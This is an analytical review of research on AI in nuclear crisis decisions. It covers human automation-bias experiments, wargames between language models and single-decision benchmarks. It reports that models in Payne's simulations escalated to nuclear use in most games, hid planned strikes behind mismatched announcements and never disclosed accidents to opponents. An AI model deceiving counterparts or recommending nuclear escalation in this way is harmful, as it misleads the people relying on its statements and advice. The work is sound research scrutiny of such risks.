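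The experiments do not test whether Russia would build such a system, or whether anyone would believe that it had, because the scenario assumes both. They also can't show how often the system would fail. The public's fear of an accident, which the MPs did not share, is an opinion about the failure rate. Schwartz and Horowitz add that the threat could count as deterrence, because it is meant to keep NATO from acting, or as compellence, because it is meant to make NATO abandon an existing commitment. The results therefore don't show whether automation helps more with one than the other.

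### Too much trust or too little?

Other experiments have tested whether people trust AI advice too much. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries ten or seven seconds to decide whether a partly hidden plane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

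People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The human adviser persuaded people more often than the AI when both were well tested, but less often when both were still in testing. Reliance on the AI also depended on how much people knew about AI and had used it. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experienced people come closer to the right level.

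The figures support the curve better than they support this interpretation. Experienced people switched less often than beginners, so by this measure they were the most averse to AI. Whether they were also the best calibrated depends on how good the advice was, and the researchers randomly made it right or wrong. Even the "extensively tested" algorithm was therefore right only about half the time. Respondents couldn't have known this, so someone may have reasonably trusted the description and still relied on the AI more than its accuracy warranted.

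Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the plane against a guide, the comparison group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 percent of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9 percent of the time. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 18 and 8 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

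Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. This figure may be badly inflated. They say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. Random advice should contradict about half of first answers, but they count 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, close to the 1,560 and 520 or so expected if every easy round with AI advice were included. If the analysis included rounds in which the AI agreed with the respondent, it counted people as rejecting correct advice when they had answered correctly, the AI confirmed their answer, and they kept it.

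This problem does not affect the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often, but that finding covers only one kind of automation bias. Nobody in the cadet experiment could make the other kind of error, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Participants in the experiment by Skitka and her colleagues did make that error.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system that a military uses to select targets. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. This preference was strongest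 when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

Only one of these experiments is about a nuclear launch, and it is the smallest. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarizes this experiment, an undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in a position like Stanislav Petrov's. They worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended striking first.

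Among people whose AI had performed well in the first four crises, 11 of 35 (31.4 percent) launched a nuclear strike. That compares with 3 of 34 (8.8 percent) among people without an AI and 4 of 44 (9.1 percent) among those whose AI had made an obvious mistake earlier. Because the groups were so small, the true effect of the reliable AI on the launch rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5 and 41 percentage points.

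| Study | Participants | Decision | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify an aircraft | Reliance on AI highest among people with some AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Identify an aircraft | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve a strike | Fewer approvals on AI advice than on human advice |
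| Tao | 113 people, mostly without relevant expertise | Launch a nuclear strike | Over three times as many launches with a reliable AI |

### Why the results clash

The Israeli soldiers seem to have trusted AI too little and Tao's participants too much, but the Israeli study compared AI advice with human advice, while Tao compared it with no advice. Tao acknowledges that people might have launched just as often if a credible human had given them the same warning.

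Similarly, the soldiers may have preferred human advice and still trusted the software too much. Suppose half the proposed targets are valid, and officers approve 90 percent of all the targets when a colleague recommends them and 75 percent when the software does. They prefer the colleague's advice, but at least a third of the strikes they approve on the software's advice are mistakes. To find out whether people trust an adviser too much, researchers have to compare their decisions with the right answers, not just with their decisions under another adviser.

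People also had different reasons to trust the AI. Tao's participants had seen it do well four times in a row. That was enough to sway many of them, though it is weak evidence, since four successes can't rule out a 50 percent error rate at the usual 95 percent standard. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits the worry that officers who rarely see a false alarm will stop doubting the machine.

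Tao's participants stopped following the AI after they saw it fail, and Tao recommends showing such failures to nuclear operators in training. But the experiment didn't include a crisis in which the AI correctly detected an attack that the other indicators missed, so we can't tell whether participants learned to judge the AI's advice or just to ignore it. Petrov was right to doubt his computer, but an officer who has learned to ignore every surprising alarm would also ignore a real one. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

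In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about 3.5 points more likely to follow the AI in the harder rounds, while describing it as well tested added less than two points. That description had more effect on the cadets, who switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. The young civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions.

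Military training could explain why the cadets did better, but this is a guess, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and they were better at the task to begin with. They scored 77 percent in practice, against 52 percent for the young civilians, who were hardly doing better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people began using chatbots between 2022 and 2025.

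In the Israeli study, the preference for human advice grew with the expected collateral damage, which is direct evidence about the effect of stakes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found a related pattern among senior officers at two American war colleges, who rated imaginary military technologies with randomly varied features. The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. They also trusted it more when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when international rules governed it. The officers were rating technology that the army would use in a large war, so their answers are better evidence about trust in equipment than about how a president would treat AI advice, although Lushenko presents them as evidence about strategic decisions.

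High stakes can't be the whole explanation, since the decision with the highest imagined stakes, Tao's nuclear launch, produced the clearest signs of over-reliance. But those stakes may not have felt real to some participants, since nearly one in eleven of those without an AI launched a nuclear strike on the basis of fairly harmless indicators.

Explanations probably affect people differently depending on how much time they have. More detailed information removed the Israeli participants' preference for human advice. Tao's participants could see every indicator behind the AI's assessment, yet many followed the assessment even when the indicators contradicted it. They had 105 seconds per crisis, or about four seconds per indicator. Lack of time may have led them to rely on the AI, but Tao did not vary the time limit.

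People may also ignore AI advice altogether. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre observed participants' choices about lethal force in realistic battlefield simulations. They concluded that people do not always take an AI system's data into account, although most researchers in the field assume they do. A questionnaire could easily miss this if it shows the recommendation on its own page just before asking for a decision.

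### From cadets and legislators to presidents

The aircraft task resembles some of the work in an early-warning center, where an officer also compares a signal with known patterns under time pressure and may get advice from software. It is much less like the decision to launch, because a president would have to judge the other side's intentions, which can't be looked up in a guide the way wing shapes can.

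Mistakes also have different consequences in a nuclear crisis. A soldier who rejects a proposed strike can usually wait for better intelligence, so distrusting the software is the cautious choice. During a missile alert, a country could lose its missiles or its leaders if it rejects a true warning, or start a nuclear war if it accepts a false one. Leaders who fear both mistakes may not react to AI advice as the Israeli soldiers did.

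The choice of participants also matters. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Joshua Kertzer analyzed 162 pairs of experiments and found that elites and the public generally respond to treatments in the same way. But the two groups can still start from different positions. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found that elites and the public differ substantially in their willingness to support such strikes. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, attributes the gap partly to the public knowing little about nuclear weapons and rarely thinking about them.

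An experimental result is hard to apply to leaders if their launch rate without an AI differs from the participants'. In Tao's study, the reliable AI raised the launch rate by about 23 percentage points, to more than three and a half times what it was without the AI. If leaders facing the same harmless-looking indicators without an AI would launch 0.5 percent of the time, multiplying their rate by the same factor would bring it to 1.8 percent, while adding the same number of points would bring it to about 23 percent. We can't determine which calculation to use from Kertzer's general finding or from an experiment on people who are already much more willing to launch.

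In the surveys of automated threats, MPs did not share the public's belief that automation made a deliberate or accidental launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better or have more faith in military testing, but they also note that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. Part of the difference may also come from the survey design, because MPs read both versions of the story while members of the public read only one. The researchers could test this by showing both versions to a new public sample.

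No head of government took part in any of these experiments, and in a real alert a president might never see the software's output. A watch officer would see it first, then brief a general, who would brief the president. The Israeli soldiers trusted human officers more than software. A president with the same preference might reject an algorithm's warning but accept the same warning from a general whose staff got it from the algorithm. Researchers could test this by showing one person the AI's advice and having a second person, who hears only from the first, make the decision.

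## Simulated nuclear crises between language models

Some researchers run wargames in which language models play every role in a crisis. These games are easy to repeat, and the models write out their reasons for each move. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." But he said models already advise human strategists, and he expects them to do so more.

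### Eight nations and 27 actions

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had eight copies of the same model run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. They tested five models from three starting points, one without any conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

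All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. Nuclear attacks were rare in all but one model. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and in the conflict-free scenario nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7 percent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

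### Payne's tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play two-player nuclear crisis games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played each of the other two six times and itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and the other had a larger army.

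In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its real one. Both models moved at the same time. If Norland played Estmark, Norland could announce a military exercise but order a nuclear strike, and Estmark would discover the mismatch only after making its own move.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 moves, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and border raids to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. They saw a description of each move in words, but not the number between −95 and 1,000 that Payne gave it. Any move at the nuclear end of the ladder had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental.

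After each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had chosen the higher rung, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' rungs. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Twelve of the games also had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won.

In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. In 16 games (76 percent), at least one side reached the level of strategic nuclear threats, which put the other country's cities at risk. The one game that stayed below the tactical threshold was GPT-5.2 against itself. It lasted 40 turns, and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons.

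Eight of the 30 available moves conceded something, if only symbolically, and the models never chose any of them. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (about 7 percent of their choices).

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it crossed the tactical threshold | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
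| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, by accident |

(The wins leave out the three games that models played against themselves.)

The models also differed in how closely their actions matched their announcements. At the lower levels of the ladder, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. Around the nuclear threshold, it went further than announced in 70 percent of cases, and its opponents failed to adapt. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time.

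Accidents happened in 18 games. The prompts suggested that a model might tell its opponent about an accident, but none did, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Horowitz doubts that a state could prove such an accident, but no model tried to.

Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents. In one, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities. An online critique of this rule is titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, but that ratio is based on only these three cases. Gemini chose the third war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario stating that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

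### The effect of a deadline

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur less than 1 percent of the time. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) calls the deadline effect one of the study's most policy-relevant findings, because a model that looks cautious in one test may be aggressive in another.

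The deadline may not be the whole cause. Payne put deadlines in only some scenarios, so the games with a deadline also had different stories from those without. In one of these stories, survival required "decisive nuclear action". In another, the model's government faced destruction and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. But he mentions that GPT-5.2 still held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when no deadline was enforced, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered. Playing every scenario both with and without a deadline would help separate the two effects.

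### How much 21 games can show

If the 21 games were a random sample of similar games, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 77 to 99 percent for tactical nuclear use and about 55 to 89 percent for strategic threats. Even the lower bounds are high, but these intervals apply only to these three models, these scenarios and these rules for winning. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because the same three models played every game, so the games are not fully independent.

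More games would narrow the intervals without removing any bias that the models share. League and Dawson compare this to weighing the same steak a hundred times while the butcher rests a thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. Payne also expected newer versions to replace all three models soon, and they have.

The 95 percent figure depends on what counts as nuclear use. Payne counts every move numbered 450 or higher, but the moves numbered 850 and 950 only threaten an attack. He reports that a model threatened a strategic attack three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games, and neither side later used a nuclear weapon in any of them, the number of games with nuclear use would fall to 17 of 21, or 81 percent.

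Payne's finding that nuclear threats rarely deterred is harder to interpret. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves (announcements and above). For moves above the tactical threshold, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28) in another. The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them.

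In the remaining 73 percent, the opponent either escalated or stayed at the same level, and Payne counts both as failures. But if a state warns its opponent not to go any further and the opponent stays at the same level, the threat may have worked. Payne's measure therefore suits compellence better than deterrence. A fair test would also compare these results with how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on its threats, so the 27 percent figure mostly reflects how opponents responded to one unreliable player.

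### Which theories did the games support?

Payne counts several classic ideas as supported, including Thomas Schelling's work on commitment, Robert Jervis's on misperception and Herman Kahn's picture of escalation as a ladder. He also finds support for power transition theory, which predicts conflict when a rising state challenges a dominant one.

Much of this support comes from the models' own explanations, which total about 780,000 words and use terms such as "credibility" and "escalation ladder". Models trained on books about strategy would probably use these terms whether or not the theories are true. The prompts also supplied some of the ideas. In the power transition scenarios, Payne told the model playing the rising state that this was its moment to challenge the established order. One model then justified a bold move by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity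 may not come again". Because the model was following its briefing, its move is weak evidence for a theory about how states behave.

Payne also thinks the games challenge some theories, including the idea that crises are stable when both sides find each other's threats credible. Opponents mostly rated Claude as credible, but when it played itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 had a similar reputation, yet its game against itself was the most peaceful of all. Two games with opposite results can't establish that credibility speeds up escalation, but they show that it doesn't guarantee restraint.

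The most widely reported challenge is to the nuclear taboo, the stigma that has discouraged nuclear use since 1945. Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?* that the models expressed little horror at nuclear war, despite reminders of how devastating it would be. They treated battlefield nuclear weapons as another step in escalation and attacks on cities as the real threshold.

The scoring may explain part of this. In the island example, the harm to Estmark from a nuclear strike was a hundred times the value of the island. In Payne's game, a tactical strike destroys some of the forces on both sides, but territory alone decides who wins, and a player can win back lost territory. If punishment does so little harm, deterrence theory predicts that threats will often fail. Under another rule, threats against cities had little effect on territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which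 gave the models a reason to use one.

### The Livermore runs

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same escalation when they set up their own game between models. Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, entered a military crisis. The models set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

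League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The models again found ways out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models started using nuclear weapons.

Each version was run only a few times, too few to show that nuclear use would be rare in the first two. Even so, the contrast with Payne's results probably comes from a difference between the two designs rather than from chance. If nuclear use happened in 77 percent of games, the low end of Payne's interval, three games in a row without it would occur only about 1 percent of the time.

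The runs can't show why Payne's results differed from League and Dawson's, because the simulations differed in two ways at once. Payne's models had a definite way to win and chose their moves from a menu, while League and Dawson's first two versions had neither feature. League and Dawson suspect that the difference in goals was responsible. Their third version supports this explanation, because it added a goal and kept the free-form moves, but it needs many more runs. They propose varying the two features separately.

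Leo Keay, in the RUSI essay, also found less extreme results than Payne. He ran hundreds of simulations of specific crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons usually appeared when one side was about to lose the regional conventional war, and their use tended to stay limited. Stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining were more common than victories.

Keay writes that tabletop exercises with people led him to similar conclusions. But he had given the model insights from wargames, along with military doctrine and historical cases, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. He also required the model to weigh escalation against restraint before every decision, which may have made restraint more likely.

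### The model, the training text or the rules?

Payne attributes much of the escalation to differences between the models. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear announcements. He suggests that GPT-5.2's training, in which people rated its answers, made it reluctant to escalate until defeat seemed certain. He notes that outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about the training. Panda and Reddie reverse the hypothesis, describing it as an explanation of why models escalate.

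The best evidence that models differ comes from a much simpler game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. From best to worst, the outcomes for a model were attacking an opponent that did nothing, both doing nothing, both attacking, and doing nothing while being attacked. Any attack ended the game. Across all versions of the game, 96 percent of the games with GPT-5 ended in war, compared with 33 percent of those with Anthropic's Sonnet.

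This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in Payne's games without a deadline, where Claude Sonnet 4 kept escalating and GPT-5.2 held back. The two studies didn't use identical model versions, but the reversal suggests that a model's aggressiveness in one game is a poor predictor of its behavior in another. A model's behavior can also change within one study. Sonnet never attacked in Chupilkin's basic game but always ended up at war when it knew how many rounds there would be.

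Panda and Reddie instead blame the text that models are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires opponents to believe they would, and officials keep their doubts private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think. Rivera and colleagues had proposed a version of this explanation in 2024 and said it still needed testing.

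GPT-4-Base seems to support this explanation. It had learned from text but had not received the later safety training, and it used nuclear weapons over 30 times as often as any other model in the conflict-free scenario. But it was also erratic, and once explained a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." A model choosing at random from 27 actions would pick any given one about 4 percent of the time, so its 7 percent rate of nuclear use may partly reflect poor understanding of the task.

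League and Dawson give a clearer example of a model reproducing what it has read. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models answer a single launch decision differently depending on the language of the prompt, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarizes the result as far fewer strikes in Japanese than in English. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may explain the difference, but the models' safety training could also work differently in the two languages. None of this evidence shows that changing the training text would change how a model plays a whole crisis.

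The third explanation, which League and Dawson favor, is that the rules and goals of the game cause the escalation. Payne's own game fits this explanation well. The side on the higher rung gained territory, so a side that conceded lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much on the same turn. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would bring disaster. The models' refusal to concede, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming", may therefore show that they understood the game.

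Chupilkin's experiment provides stronger evidence because it changed one rule at a time, with 80 games per version. When the models didn't know how long the game would last, 65 percent of games ended in war. Letting them exchange messages reduced this to 42.5 percent, and adding a third player raised it to 81 percent. When the models learned the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, although ten rounds had been the limit all along.

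Game theory predicts this last result. In the final round, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. Each side can foresee this and so has a reason to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Some models wrote out this argument, which appears in many textbooks, so they may have been reciting it. The experiment still shows that a single fact about the rules can outweigh large differences between models.

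Instructions can have a similar effect. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model. When they told it to write down ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They did not measure whether the nations still achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have looked successful. In a two-model strategy game called *Age of LLM* (2026), the prompt opened by naming nuclear and military victory and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw. The paper acknowledges that this probably contributed to its lopsided results.

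The rules have the strongest evidence, because researchers have changed them while holding the models constant. But they can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 kept losing Payne's open-ended games while escalating less than the rules rewarded. The training text is the least tested of the three explanations and is hard to separate from the others. A model may have learned from strategic writing what a state does when told to win. If so, the text would affect its play only when the game gave it that goal.

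### Is it a wargame if nobody plays?

Panda and Reddie think it's a category error to treat games between models as wargames. They see wargames as a way to study human judgment, including what players overlook, how they argue and how a team restrains or encourages its members. A game between models produces data about models. They grant that this data may help developers adjust the models' behavior, but they think it reveals little about a nuclear crisis run by people. They would rather use AI to write scenarios, analyze transcripts and help human players think through an opponent's options.

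League and Dawson agree that we learn much more from these games about models than about how people would fight. They object to restricting the word "wargame" to games played by people, because they expect future decisions to come from teams of people and AI. If so, a game without AI leaves out part of the decision-maker. They would define wargaming as the study of how decision-makers think, human or not.

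This answers the objection about the word, but it supports a different kind of game from the ones described here. In Payne's tournament, the models acted as the heads of government. If Norland's president only consulted a model, officials might reject its advice, soften it or use it to justify what they already wanted to do. A model that recommends nuclear use in most simulated crises could influence such a group a great deal or hardly at all. Games with only models can identify worrying advice, but measuring its effect requires games that include human players.

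Payne himself says that simulations are useful for studying strategy only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. They can do this for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared experts with models and found the models significantly more aggressive, according to Payne. But League and Dawson point out that there are no human decisions to compare the models with on the top rungs.

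## Tests of language models on single decisions

A game between models has many interacting parts, so when it ends in nuclear war, researchers struggle to tell which part was responsible. Some therefore give a model one decision at a time. The model reads about a crisis and recommends an action, then the researchers change a single detail and ask again. The method resembles a survey experiment, except that a model can answer the same question thousands of times with no memory of its earlier answers. Because no opponent responds, these tests measure a model's advice at one moment but not what would follow from it.

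### One question, five answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, built by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, is by far the largest of these tests. Two experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, drawing on scholarship about real crises but removing details that would identify the crises. In 76 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The other 75 cover arms control, efforts to stop another state's nuclear program, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by varying which country makes the decision and adding sentences to many of the scenarios. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

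In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force, and no answer counts as correct.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | All five runs agreed | Runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
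| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

(The first three columns of figures are shares of answers to the escalation questions, and the last two are shares of prompts.)

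Nuclear threats and nuclear use made up between 8 percent (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM) of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. A model choosing at random among the five options would have picked a nuclear one 40 percent of the time. The eight models were also more willing to hold back than the models in Payne's games, which never conceded anything. But holding back had no penalty here, whereas in Payne's games a model could lose territory by doing so.

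The models often contradicted themselves, giving the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. Some prompts produced much steadier answers than others, but if a model had given its usual answer with the same probability on every prompt, that probability would have been about 84.5 percent (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43). An official who asked once would then get an unusual answer roughly one time in six.

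Some of the disagreements were minor, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. But on 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others, and on 11 percent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and no escalation in others. GLM and DeepSeek, which chose nuclear options most often, were the least consistent. Consistency does not guarantee caution, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often.

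The researchers reshuffled the options before each run, so some of the disagreement could come from models favoring certain positions on the list. In the escalation questions, they found that these preferences were small: a model chose each position in between 17 and 23 percent of its answers.

A model's behavior on one topic was a poor guide to its behavior on another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it rejected arms control cooperation more often than five of the other seven. On whether a state should build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it about 99 percent of the time or more. The questions may have encouraged this near-unanimity. Each of them included an official's opinion, which in the published example was a worry about violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the researchers did not test a version without it. When another state was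 building the weapons, most answers favored a middle course between doing nothing and forceful intervention. (These figures need some caution, because the published example labels a military operation "no intervention" and inaction "high intervention", apparently by mistake.)

Multiple choice can also force a model into a position it would not otherwise take. To check for this, the benchmark's researchers took one prompt from each of 17 scenarios and added "None of the above", with room for a different recommendation. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation (19 percent) and in 28 of 72 answers on the other topics (39 percent). The two scenario writers then separately compared these 40 proposals with the original options. For 28 proposals, at least one writer thought the closest option was the model's usual answer, but both thought so for only 20. Of the 12 proposals that neither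 writer matched to the model's usual answer, eight leaned toward restraint or cooperation and four toward force.

The escalation results therefore seem fairly robust to the answer format, but the arms control results do not. Models chose "None of the above" in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. GLM declined to cooperate in 72 percent of its answers in the main test, but it might have bargained in some of them if the menu had allowed it.

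### Which country, and which language

How often the models chose nuclear options depended heavily on which country they were advising. Averaged across the models in the benchmark, these options made up 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. GLM chose them in 55 percent of answers for North Korea and 13 percent for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise the same.

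This could be sound strategic advice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a weak state may have few other ways to frighten a strong one. The advice could also reflect how English-language writing portrays North Korea. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no correct answers to compare the advice with. The models did draw on some real doctrine. In the "None of the above" check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

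Adding pressure to the scenario had a smaller effect. One version of each escalation prompt warned that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical strike affected only DeepSeek. The warning about survival never appeared on its own, so we can't tell whether the warning or the mention of a strike caused these changes.

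*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* varies the language of the prompt, which should matter even less. Two countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium. After nine scripted rounds, the model advises Alpha on the tenth and final round. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys Beta and wins the game with no possibility of retaliation. Deterrence therefore plays no part, and only something like the nuclear taboo could keep the model from recommending a launch. Nine models faced this decision 30 times in each of four languages, in three versions of the game.

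When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was far ahead and had no need to launch, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing, the language made little difference (97 percent in English and 90 percent in Japanese). Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was far ahead (13 percent, compared with 53 percent in English). Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched at least two-thirds of the time in every language and version.

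The study then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the version in which Alpha was far ahead:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning had the larger effect. Both figures in the first row come from the same English scenario, so a faulty translation of the scenario can't explain the difference between them. But Sonnet launched in 40 percent of English runs with no instruction about reasoning, and in 93 percent when told to reason in English, as it presumably would have done anyway. That instruction had almost as much effect as a change of language, even though it had no strategic content.

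In Japanese, Sonnet's reasoning often mentioned civilian deaths or moral duty, although the prompt mentioned neither. Among the 30 English runs with Alpha far ahead, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 where it used moral vocabulary and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. This doesn't show that the vocabulary caused the restraint, because the model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

### Steadier answers and calmer ones

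Both of these studies make the model choose from a list of options. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, instead let five older models answer in their own words. The models advised an American president in a confrontation with China over Taiwan, and the researchers compared answers to the same prompt in sets of 20.

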